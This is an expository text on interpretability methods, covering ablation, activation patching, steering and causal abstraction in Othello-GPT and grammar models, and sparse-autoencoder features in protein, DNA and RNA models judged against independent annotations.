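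A component that seems specialized for a task may matter less than it appears to. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) studies a transformer that writes molecules as strings of characters. A repeated digit marks where a ring closes, so C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms. When the network closed a ring, the attention head that best located the opening digit gave it 30.7% of its attention. With this head switched off, 79.6% of the generated molecules were valid, compared with an average of 90.3% when the researchers switched off a random head. Another head gave the opening digit only 3.3% of its attention, but with that head switched off, 25.4% of the molecules were valid.

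### Four kinds of intervention

The simplest intervention removes something. To remove a direction u, scaled to length one, from the activations h, researchers compute

h′ = h − (h · u) u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), removing the component of h along u leaves (0, 4). In a language model, u might distinguish singular subjects from plural ones. If the model relies on this direction alone to make that distinction, it should no longer reliably choose "The dogs bark" over "The dogs barks" after the removal.

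A second method, activation patching, replaces activations with those from another input. Researchers run the model on "The dog" and on "The dogs", and copy the activations for the noun from the first run into the second. If these activations encode whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should give "barks" a higher probability than "bark", although its input still contains "dogs".

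Researchers can also add a direction u to a network's activations h, giving h′ = h + αu, where α sets the strength. Varadi and colleagues trained a probe to predict how many more bonds an atom can form, and its accuracy was 99.08% in the best layer. Adding the probe's direction to the activations shifted probability from single bonds to double and triple bonds, as chemistry would suggest. The direction therefore influences the prediction, but adding it rarely changed which bond the network ranked first.

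The fourth method tests a proposed algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. Its central operation is the interchange intervention, which fixes an internal variable at the value it would have for a different input. Researchers intervene in this way on both the algorithm and the network, then compare the outputs.

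Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher proposes that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test whether a particular location in the activations holds S, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3 but replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the location holds S, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it holds only x, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it holds the finished sum, the output should be 15. An output of 6 would mean that the replacement had no effect.

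Ordinary patching tests whether the output changes, while the interchange test also checks whether it changes to the value the algorithm gives. Geiger and colleagues measure the agreement over many pairs of inputs, which allows for algorithms that describe a network only approximately. The pairs need to be chosen carefully, because if most swaps leave the algorithm's output unchanged, a network whose output doesn't depend on the location will still agree with the algorithm most of the time.

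### Flipping a disc inside Othello-GPT

Suppose it is black's turn and a row on the board contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the row would no longer make the move legal. Li and colleagues made changes like this to Othello-GPT's internal board, without changing the list of moves, and checked whether the predicted moves fitted the edited board.

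They used their nonlinear probe to make the edit. If x is the list of activations and B′ is the board with one disc flipped, the update is

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the board that the probe reads from x, and L measures how far this is from B′. The derivative gives the direction in which the mismatch grows fastest, so a small step the other way brings the probe's reading closer to B′. The researchers repeated this step several times. They edited only the activations at the latest move, but did so in each of the last five layers, because a single edit did not last. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc to its original colour, and only the later edits made the change stick.

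If the edited board has N legal moves, the score compares them with the network's N most probable moves, and counts both the illegal moves on the network's list and the legal moves missing from it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the test with a much simpler edit,

x′ = x + α · v

where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square. They added it in every layer. The table gives the average number of errors per case. Its third column scores the unedited network against the edited board.

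| Change to the internal board | Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, board reachable by legal play | nonlinear | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, board unreachable by legal play | nonlinear | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | linear | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | linear | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc in the second half of the game | linear | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The two lists are equally long, so each illegal move on one takes the place of a legal move and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means about one wrong move in 17 cases.

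These results are strong evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves. The unreachable boards are the most important evidence because no training game could have led to them, so a table linking familiar positions to their legal moves would have no entry for them. Li and colleagues also edited each square in turn and measured how much each edit changed the probability of a given move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal.

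The network may use more than the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's output weights to its earlier layers to find the first layer that yielded all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, this layer often came before the first one in which the probe got all 64 squares right. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may suffice. But the edits worked in the second half of the game too. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several routes to a prediction, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it using the board.

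### Removing the board directions

An edit could fail to change the output if the network kept a second copy of the board elsewhere in the same activations. Singh, Wen and colleagues looked for such a copy in OthelloGPT (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025). They trained linear probes, one for each square, that were right 99.4% of the time. They then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were right 33% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the representation is unique.

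The retrained probe's reported accuracy of 33% matches random guessing if the three labels are equally common. In the games of Li and colleagues, however, always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time, and a retrained probe should do at least that well. Either the test used balanced labels or the new probe did worse than a constant guess. In both cases, a linear probe seems to have had little information left to use. The check does not rule out a nonlinear copy of the information, and it covers only one layer. Later layers can still receive information from earlier moves.

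### Detecting illegal moves

Representing the board differs from representing the rules that change it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how Othello-GPT's activations respond to three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and playing a move that is legal only for the opponent. Linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones, and the three illegal kinds from each other.

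The researchers then built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It starts from the distance that the activations z travel between consecutive moves,

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖

and rescales this by what is normal for legal games at that point. The score for move t compares the four steps from t onwards with the four before it, and is high if the steps have become unusually short. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. For moves that trapped nothing the figure was 76%, and for occupied squares 60%. Using features from one type of sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations raised the overall figure to about 75%.

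This is weaker evidence than the board edits. The causal test would be to push the activations towards an illegal move, which Cao and colleagues leave to future work. An illegal move also produces a sequence unlike anything in the training data, so the activations might change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the network does not represent the broken rule.

The network also doesn't follow the rules perfectly. Its top choice is almost always legal, but the total probability it gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% by move 58.

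### A board computed by many narrow rules

The edits show that the network uses a board, but not how it computes one. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that the network applies many independent rules, each concerning a small part of the board. In one of their examples, if someone has just played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, a neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the player who has just moved is now the opponent and may have trapped those discs. When it is wrong, later layers correct the error.

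Lin and colleagues found similar neurons for choosing moves. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each playable square. They found 610 neurons that each responded almost only to a few patterns for one move. In three of the later layers, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns. Switching one off lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer, however, switching one off raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there seem to suppress moves.

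Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to every neuron. Each tree was a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. With at most four questions in a row, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers. Replacing such neurons with the outputs of their trees left the network's accuracy high, while removing them from whole layers reduced it sharply.

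They also tested whether the trees identify what particular neurons do. For each square, they switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, such as a diagonal. They then measured the effect on a move to that square when only that pattern made the move legal and, as a control, when only a different pattern made it legal. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the centre, where the differences were clearest.

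| Effect on the legal move | Tested pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly contribute more to the patterns their trees describe. The average fall in probability is only twice as large, but near-total losses are ten times as common. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to find it. Singh and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and add that single neurons may be the wrong unit for studying computations that involve many of them.

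### Whether narrow rules amount to composition

Legality is a feature on a larger scale than single squares, however the network computes it. One example is an empty square with two lines leading away from it, counting only the two nearest squares on each line.

| Board | First line | Second line | Legal move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theirs, mine | empty, empty | yes |
| 2 | empty, empty | theirs, mine | yes |
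| 3 | theirs, empty | theirs, empty | no |
| 4 | empty, mine | empty, mine | no |

Taken together, boards 1 and 2 have the same contents on the same squares as boards 3 and 4. As with the matching halves, this means that no sum of scores for single squares can separate the legal boards from the others.

The narrow rules probably also compose this feature from parts. The network has features for the state of each square, and the edits show that it computes legal moves from them. Any one of a move's patterns makes it legal. The same square also appears in many patterns, so 1,036 patterns can cover an enormous number of boards, including unreachable ones, which a lookup table of whole boards could not do.

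Commenters on the post by Lin and colleagues point out that a program that loops over the board, checking each square for trapped discs, also performs a long series of local checks. If all the checks happened at once, an observer might see only a mass of unrelated rules. An eight-layer transformer has to work partly in parallel, because it can't update a board one move at a time for up to 60 moves.

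The objection is that the rules apply only to particular squares. Someone who understands trapping needs to learn it only once, but the network seems to have separate neurons for discs trapped on neighboring diagonals, even though the relation is the same. If so, it learned each pattern separately, much as a locally connected network learns the same feature again at every position.

I think the first argument is right about the definition of composition used here, which requires reusable parts but not a rule that works everywhere. The second argument counts against the stronger claim that the network has learned the general rule for trapping discs. One could test that claim by removing from the training data every game in which a certain pattern makes a move legal. A network with a general rule, unlike one with separate rules, should still predict the move. Leaving out one of the opening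 moves, as Li and colleagues did, does not test this, because most local patterns probably still occur in the remaining games.

### Valid turns without a coherent map

The board edits test only the next move, which may be too easy a test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) shows this problem in a model trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes, which predicts valid turns even though the street map implied by its outputs is incoherent.

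The test compares pairs of partial routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a consistent map should accept exactly the same continuations after both. A model trained on random routes passed 100% of the time when the test compared only single next turns. It passed 50% of the time when the test used longer continuations, which can reveal differences that appear only several turns later. Single turns reveal little because many intersections allow the same ones, so a model can predict a valid turn without representing which intersection it has reached.

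A second test introduces detours by replacing the model's chosen move with another legal one. Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games treated different routes to the same board consistently and played almost perfectly after detours. The version trained on championship games treated such routes inconsistently and failed as soon as the detours began. Its top choice was also illegal 5.17% of the time, and probes read its board much less accurately than the other version's. Cao and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they conclude from these results that a model can be nearly perfect at predicting legal moves and have an almost perfectly readable board while only memorising sequences.

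The map test checks whether long sequences of outputs fit a single world without examining the activations, whereas the board edits change the activations but test only the next move. Researchers could combine the two by flipping a disc and then checking whether the network's outputs stay consistent with the edited board for the next ten moves. They would have to repeat the edit at each move, because the original list of moves remains in the input.

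### Erasing grammar

In Othello, researchers know exactly which squares to edit. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) achieved similar control for grammar in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* by generating all the sentences from known rules. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese or to turn English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "gave the pen on the table to Liam". In the test sentences, they described indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

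The networks were almost perfect on familiar structures, but with indirect objects they translated only 47.0% of sentences and produced 55.3% of formulas correctly. With subjects, they got almost nothing right. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that generalised better, by switching off some of its weights without changing the others. For indirect objects, the subnetworks reached about 91% on both tasks.

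To test whether these subnetworks relied on syntax, the researchers used a method called LEACE to erase syntactic information from every layer in turn. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can use them to predict a chosen label better than a constant guess. The labels marked either where phrases begin and end or which grammatical relation each word has to another.

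Erasing all phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy on the new sentences to almost zero. Erasing all grammatical relations did the same for formulas, but not for translation. The most informative test erased only the boundaries of phrases that describe indirect objects. A fully compositional solution would need exactly these boundaries, so erasing them should also have reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy fell much less, and Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetworks partly relied on something other than composition. In translation, this other solution appeared early in training, while the part that depended on syntax developed more slowly.

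Adding training sentences in which relative clauses described indirect objects raised accuracy on the new structure by about 40%. With the specific syntactic features erased, the same additions raised accuracy only slightly, so most of the improvement depended on those features.

Erasure can mislead by removing too little or too much. Kumon and Yanaka checked whether it had removed too little by training new probes afterward. In almost every setting, these failed to label every word correctly in even one sentence. This check is lenient, because a probe that labeled most words correctly in every sentence would still count as failing. They checked whether erasure had removed too much by testing whether the activations still allowed word-by-word translation, which doesn't need syntax. For the full network, accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 88.8% after they erased phrase boundaries. The search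 for subnetworks used examples of the new structure, so some of the ability may have come from the search itself, although the researchers chose a method known to learn little on its own.

### Unnatural activations, backups and meaning

An edit can push activations into states that no input would produce. The network's response may then reflect how it handles those states rather than how it normally works. Setting a neuron to zero has this problem if the neuron is rarely near zero, and adding a direction has it if the coefficient α is too large. Copying activations from another input helps because each copied value occurs naturally, but the combination of copied and original activations may still not.

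The objection applies more to some results than to others. If an edit makes a network fail, the cause may be damage unrelated to the feature. Such damage is much harder to invoke as an explanation when the edited network produces the right legal moves for a board it has never encountered. An edit that produces a specific, correct change is therefore better evidence than one that only lowers accuracy. The erasure results for grammar are the weaker kind of evidence, so the checks on word translation matter.

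Backup pathways create the opposite problem, because an edit may have little effect even though the network normally uses the feature. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Othello-GPT may be doing something similar when it restores an edited disc. Nanda and colleagues also found that edits worked only if they covered enough layers, and suggest that later layers either still receive the old information from earlier ones or repair the damage. A small effect from a single edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a feature. Removing several candidates together, or editing several layers, is a fairer test.

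Showing that an edit changes a network's output also doesn't establish what the edited variable means. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. Suppose one person thinks Othello-GPT represents the colour of each disc and whose turn it is, while another thinks it represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs". Both would predict the same legal moves after a disc is flipped, so a successful edit doesn't show which of them is right.

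An interchange test could show whether the activations for a square represent a disc's colour or its ownership. The test would copy the activations for a square holding a black disc from a position with white to move into a position with black to move. The disc should then count as black's own if the activations represent colour, or as the opponent's if they represent ownership, and different moves would be legal in each case. The linear edits already favour ownership, because the same "mine" direction worked whichever player was to move.

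## Checking learned features against independent domain knowledge

Researchers could flip a disc in Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board because they knew beforehand which structures to look for. In a protein model they often don't know this, but they can extract features from the activations without labels and then compare the features with categories that biologists established by other means. For example, one feature might be active on nearly every zinc finger, a small protein unit that folds around a zinc ion, and on almost nothing else. If the match is too good to come from chance or simple cues in the sequence, the network has presumably learned the category.

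This argument has an advantage over probing, because a feature found without labels, unlike a probe, did not train on the category. But the advantage depends on the annotation being independent of the feature, which requires three things:

- Neither the network nor the method that extracted the feature trained on the annotation.
- The annotation did not come from a similar model, which might share the network's mistakes.
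- The researchers fixed the annotation, and the rule for scoring a match, before they chose the feature.

*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reserves some features for known biological categories and trains them to predict the annotations for those categories. Such features are easier to name, but their agreement with the annotations is not a discovery, because they were trained to agree. At best, it shows that the activations contain information about the categories, as a probe would.

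Structures predicted by AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, are a borderline case for the second condition, independence. AlphaFold learns partly from patterns in related sequences, as protein language models do, so both may be wrong about the same proteins. Labels from human curators can also be less independent than they appear. If curators labelled a domain because its sequence contains a known pattern, a feature that detects the same pattern agrees with their rule, not with a laboratory measurement.

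### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Researchers usually extract such features with a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations x at one position, such as one amino acid, and rewrites it in four steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for each of n features, z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). The number n is usually much larger than the number of activations.
2. A sparsity rule keeps most strengths at zero. Some autoencoders pay a penalty for the sum of all strengths, while others keep only the K largest.
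3. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, giving x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.
4. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions dᵢ to reduce the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², plus λ Σ zᵢ if there is a penalty.

For example, suppose two activations have values (3, 4) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features together reconstruct the activations exactly, with strengths 3 and 4. The third does so alone, with strength 5. The penalty is proportional to 7 for the pair and 5 for the third feature, so training favours the third feature.

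The autoencoder's training loss includes no biological categories. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and still miss something that later computations need. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for this problem with ESMFold, a system that predicts folded structures from the activations of a protein language model with 3 billion weights. When ESMFold used only one layer's activations, its predictions for 17 proteins differed from the laboratory structures by 2.9 ångströms on average (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The average difference was 3.2 ångströms with the autoencoder's reconstruction of those activations, and 15.1 with no activations.

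An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's activations well even if its features aren't the units the network computes with. Parsan and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features.

### Scoring a match

To compare a feature with an annotation, researchers choose a threshold above which the feature counts as active. Precision is the share of active positions that carry the annotation. Recall is the share of annotated positions on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them,

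F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

and is high only if both are high.

Suppose a test set contains 50 copies of a protein domain (a section that folds as a unit), each 200 amino acids long. A feature is active on 120 amino acids, 90 of which lie inside the domain. Its precision is 90/120 = 0.75, but its recall is only 90/10,000 = 0.009, so F1 is about 0.02. If those 90 amino acids are spread across 40 of the 50 copies, counting recall by domain instead gives 40/50 = 0.8 and raises F1 to 0.77.

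Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, introduced the second method, counting domains rather than amino acids, because many of their features were more specific than the annotations. One feature was active at just two positions in each of the test set's 45 tyrosine recombinase domains and nowhere else. Its recall was 0.011 when they counted amino acids and 1.0 when they counted domains.

This is a reasonable way to credit a specific feature, but the score no longer measures whether the feature covers the domain, or even locates it. Suppose the domain fills 200 of the 250 positions in every protein that contains it. A feature that is active only in these proteins, at ten random positions in each, will have a precision of about 0.8 and a recall by domain of almost 1, so its F1 will be about 0.89, even though its activations don't indicate where the domain begins or ends.

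Choosing the best of many features inflates the score in a different way. Suppose that 10 of 20 proteins contain a certain domain, and that 10,240 meaningless features are each active or inactive at random in every protein. By chance, about two of these features will correctly indicate whether the domain is present in at least 18 of the 20 proteins, giving an F1 of about 0.9. On 20 new proteins, the same features will be correct for an average of 10.

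Simon and Zou compared 10,240 features with 433 annotations at five thresholds, or about 22 million combinations per layer. Some of these would match by chance, so they selected matches on 25,000 proteins and scored them on another 25,000. This removes nearly all chance matches, but not those that depend on resemblance between related proteins, because a random split is likely to put relatives in both halves.

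### Protein features and the Swiss-Prot annotations

The annotations came from Swiss-Prot, a database where experts record known sites, motifs and domains of proteins. Simon and Zou trained autoencoders on each layer of a small version of ESM-2, a protein language model that learned by filling in hidden amino acids. This version has 8 million weights and 320 activations per position. Up to 2,548 autoencoder features in a layer reached an F1 above 0.5 with some annotation in both halves of the data, and together they matched up to 143 different annotations. At most 46 of a layer's original activations, which Simon and Zou call neurons, passed the same test, and they matched 15 annotations.

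The raw counts exaggerate the difference, because the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The shares are 25% of features (2,548 of 10,240) and 14% of neurons (46 of 320). The number of different annotations matched is more informative, though a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each one.

Simon and Zou repeated the procedure on a network whose weights they had shuffled. None of its features matched a biological annotation, although hundreds matched single amino acids. The matches to biological annotations therefore depend on what the network learned. But the control doesn't show that the network learned anything larger than short, conserved pieces of sequence, because a trained network may recognise those much better than a shuffled one.

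Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, used a stricter test. They fixed a list of 110 annotations before seeing any results and left out those that only name an amino acid. For each annotation, they compared annotated positions with other positions in the same proteins, so a unit that only detected the protein family would not score well. They chose the best single unit on half the proteins and scored it on the other half. The score, AUC, is the probability that the unit ranks a random annotated position above a random unannotated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

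| Best single unit among | AUC, 8 million weights | AUC, 650 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the layer's output | 0.833 | 0.872 |
| Neurons inside the feedforward layers | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Units of a network that generates activations | 0.903 | 0.932 |

On this test, the features from InterPLM were hardly better than the plain activations in the small model, and no better in the larger one. However, the test penalizes sparse features, because a feature active at only two positions in a long domain doesn't rank the rest of the domain above its surroundings.

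The units in the last row come from a diffusion model that Hinjos and Urcelay trained to produce realistic ESM-2 activations. They were the best single detectors, but they contained mostly the same information as the autoencoder features, divided up differently. In the small model, a diffusion unit beat the best autoencoder feature on 104 annotations, but a combination of up to 20 autoencoder features did as well as the unit on 94 of them. A match with an annotation is good evidence that the activations contain information about the category, but it does not show that the matching feature is a natural part of the network.

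### What a larger model adds

Parsan and colleagues applied Simon and Zou's scoring method to two versions of ESM-2. The autoencoder for each model had 20,480 features, with an average of 100 active at a time, so dictionary size cannot explain the difference between the two models' results. The table shows the number of annotations that at least one feature matched with an F1 above 0.5.

| Type of annotation | Number tested | Matched, 8 million weights | Matched, 3 billion weights |
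|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 72 | 195 |
| Regions | 55 | 13 | 20 |
| Motifs | 37 | 3 | 5 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| All types, including others | 476 | 95 | 233 |

A second type of autoencoder, which arranges its features in nested groups, matched 72 annotations in the small model and 233 in the large one. More of the biologists' categories appear as single features in the larger model.

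The score may favour domains over motifs because domains are much longer. One active position anywhere inside a domain of 200 amino acids is enough to find it. A motif may be only a few amino acids long, and a feature that is active two positions too early counts as wrong. The gap between 76% for domains and 14% for motifs therefore partly reflects the scoring, and the success with domains is weaker evidence for larger structures than it appears.

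### Domains or their local signatures

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) adapted a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures and answer questions about protein function. The model, also called RumiFold, receives each amino acid as a list of activations from ESM-C, a protein language model. Lu and colleagues trained autoencoders on the internal values that RumiFold reads when it answers a question, and compared the resulting features with more than 9,000 annotations. They labeled a feature only if it predicted an annotation on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did.

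By this rule, 13.7% of features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. Most of the labelled features detected a protein family or domain and were active on only a few amino acids in each member. About one feature in a hundred was specific to a kind of amino acid. The best of these detected the histidines that bind the molecule ubiquinone, with an F1 of 0.96.

The untrained dictionary is a control for the autoencoder, and the shuffled network is a control for the protein model. Neither control measures how much short pieces of sequence can predict on their own, which would be the baseline here.

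RumiFold also does not meet the first condition for independence, because it had trained on labels for protein function, active sites and binding sites, many of them from Swiss-Prot. This training cannot explain the overall rate, since 21.3% of the features from ESM-C itself received labels. But it might explain why 19 of 69 kinds of active site had their own feature in the fully trained RumiFold and only 7 did in ESM-C. Lu and colleagues attribute such differences to learning to fold proteins.

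A feature that is active on a few amino acids in every member of a protein family could work in two ways. It might detect a local signature, a short stretch of sequence that the family shares, or it might be active there only if the rest of the domain is also present. The position of the activity isn't enough to tell which, because a transformer's activations at one position can depend on the entire protein. To tell them apart, researchers could keep the short stretch and replace everything around it with unrelated sequence. The feature would stay active if it detects the signature, but not if it requires the rest of the domain. Researchers would also need to run the reverse test, changing only the stretch and leaving its surroundings intact.

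In a related experiment, Lu and colleagues tested how much RumiFold depends on long-range information. They chose functions that the model identified when it could relate all positions in the protein chain, then restricted each position to information from those within a set distance. The model still identified the function in 18% of cases with no access to other positions, 62% with access to positions up to eight away, and 85% with access to those up to 32 away. Long-range information therefore mattered for some proteins, but much of the ability needed only nearby amino acids. Distant positions may contribute more than this test measured, because the activations from ESM-C had already combined information from the whole chain.

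Simon and Zou provide a small but clearer example of a feature that relates several positions. Collagen contains a glycine at every third position, and three of their features were active on glycines in such repeats. They tested these features on the sequence MGPP?PP, where G is glycine, P is proline and the question mark is a hidden amino acid. When they increased the features' strengths on the visible glycine only, the network gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position, three places later. When they did the same with features for glycine in general, only the prediction at the edited position changed. The repeat features therefore influenced predictions as their description implies, though a repeat of three is a very simple pattern.

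Activating a feature that closely matches a known structure does not guarantee that the model will generate that structure. Hinjos and Urcelay took the feature that best matched zinc fingers, with an F1 of 0.907, and forced it to be active while ESM-2 generated new sequences. None of the sequences contained a zinc finger. One possible reason is that a zinc finger needs particular amino acids at several separate positions, and activating the feature uniformly at every position does not coordinate them. Another is that the feature responds to zinc fingers without helping to produce them.

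### How much related sequences explain

The simplest alternative explanation for a learned category is often family resemblance, since related proteins tend to share domains and functions. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sorted 974 enzymes into 161 classes using features from an autoencoder trained on ESM-C, and compared the results with two baselines. A classifier given only the 64 most active features of each protein was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for one given only the three-letter pieces in each sequence. Giving each protein the class of its most similar known sequence, as found by the standard search program BLASTp, was right 80.5% of the time.

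The features contain more information than a list of short pieces. But the comparison with BLASTp suggests that much of their accuracy could come from recognising related enzymes, without any representation of how an enzyme works. Adding the strengths of the features raised accuracy to 85.6%, and other results also suggest that the features do more than identify obvious relatives. The classifier's first five guesses included the right class for 62.1% of the 123 enzymes for which BLASTp found no match. When the researchers left an entire class out of training and asked only for the broader type of reaction, predictions from the features were right 47.7% of the time and predictions from the short pieces 26.6%, compared with 14.3% by chance.

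A similar problem arises for RumiFold on a test of writing short descriptions of proteins. Copying the answer for the nearest training protein scored 67.3, slightly more than RumiFold's 66.2. On proteins that share less than 30% of their sequence with any training protein, RumiFold scored higher, with 45.9 against 42.5 for copying. Agreement with known biology is therefore more informative on proteins without close relatives in the training data.

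### Binding motifs, exons and RNA hairpins

DNA models receive even smaller elements, the four nucleotides A, C, G and T. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) extracted 8,192 features from HyenaDNA, a small model trained on the human genome. Some features matched single nucleotides, and others matched binding motifs, short patterns where gene-regulating proteins attach. Precision was fairly high for both kinds, but recall varied.

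The binding motifs came from JASPAR, a database that describes each motif by how often each nucleotide occurs at each position. Software finds likely binding sites by scoring each nucleotide in a stretch of DNA and adding the scores. The annotation for each stretch therefore comes from an additive model. A feature that matches the annotation shows that the network detects a short pattern, but not that it represents a larger-scale feature relative to single nucleotides. The match also doesn't show that a protein binds there in a living cell, which only an experiment can establish.

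Evo 2, a DNA model trained on genomes from all domains of life, is a more ambitious case. Its developers report features that match exon boundaries and elements of protein structure. In many organisms, the cell cuts some stretches, called introns, out of a gene's RNA copy and joins the remaining exons together. The DNA doesn't label the boundaries explicitly, but introns nearly always begin with GT and end with AG. Marking every GT and AG would therefore find nearly every boundary, but with very low precision, because a given pair also occurs by chance about once in 16 positions if all nucleotides are equally common. A convincing test would compare the feature with the best prediction from a few dozen nucleotides around each boundary.

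Predicting protein structure from DNA needs a different baseline. Three nucleotides encode one amino acid, and some amino acids are more common than others in helices, one of the regular shapes that a protein chain forms. Adding up a score for each triplet can therefore partly predict where the helices are. Only accuracy above this baseline would suggest that the model represents how the amino acids combine.

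Kim and Nam (2026), in *SAE-RNA*, looked for structure in a model of RNA, a molecule that can fold back on itself. Paired stretches form stems, and the unpaired turn at the end of a stem is a hairpin loop. Kim and Nam found features that were active mainly in stems or in loops, but many of these responded to runs of one base. One feature labeled "Poly-G" was also labeled "Stem helix" because about 55% of its active positions were in stems. That figure means little unless we know what share of all Gs lies in stems. If that share is also 55%, the feature detects only runs of G.

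In discussing their results, Kim and Nam caution that without outside validation, it is hard to tell whether a feature reflects a meaningful motif, a correlated sequence cue or noise.

### Words in a stream of letters

Word boundaries in written language, a structure every reader knows, allow a similar test. Suppose developers train a network to predict text one letter at a time, after removing all the spaces. The original text shows where the boundaries were, and it meets all three conditions for independence because the researchers have the answers before they look for a feature. If the spaces remain, the test is trivial, since a feature can match the boundaries by detecting the space character.

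Even when text has no spaces, a feature can match word boundaries without representing words. After "th", the next letter is often "e", but many different letters can follow a complete word, so prediction tends to become harder where a word ends. A feature that tracks how uncertain the network is about the next letter will therefore match many boundaries.

A fair baseline would predict boundaries from the few letters on each side and from the network's uncertainty. Ambiguous strings would make the test harder. The letters "nowhere" can be one word or "now here", and "together" can be "to get her". A rule that uses only these letters must give the same answer for both readings, so a feature that marks the boundary correctly has to depend on the rest of the sentence. If the network receives only the preceding text, the words that show which reading is correct must come before the ambiguous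 string.

### Labels written by a language model

Most features match no database annotation. In InterPLM, fewer than 20% of features across the layers matched a Swiss-Prot annotation. Researchers therefore often ask a language model to describe what activates the rest.

Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about proteins in which a feature was active to different degrees, and asked it to describe the feature. They then gave it that description, along with information about other proteins, and asked it to predict how strongly the feature would activate on them. For 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. This tests the descriptions, because a vague or mistaken one would not help predict activation on new proteins.

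However, the test covers only the strongest response in each protein, not where it occurs. Claude also received Swiss-Prot information about the new proteins. A description such as "active in kinases" could therefore succeed whenever that information identifies a kinase, even if the feature responds to a short signature or something else that kinases share. The score shows that the description predicts the feature's behaviour, not that its biological explanation is correct.

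The enzyme features studied by Hu, Cheng and colleagues show how persuasive labels can be. GPT-5 described all 16,384 features. Its description of the feature that gave the most information about hydrolases, enzymes that break bonds using water, mentions the geometry of their catalytic site, which fits what biochemists know. But the feature's mutual information with the enzyme class was only 0.025, at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme in their dataset is a hydrolase. Many features together predict the class well, and a plausible label for one of them does not explain how they do it.

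Labels can also be circular. Kim and Nam gave GPT-5 the known stems and loops at each feature's active positions, then checked some of the resulting labels against the same kind of structural annotation. This can catch a misreading of the evidence, but it can't independently confirm the labels. A stronger check would hide the structures from the labelling model, or have it label features from an untrained network as well. If the labels for the untrained network sounded equally convincing, then how convincing a label sounds would be weak evidence for it.

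### When the database is incomplete

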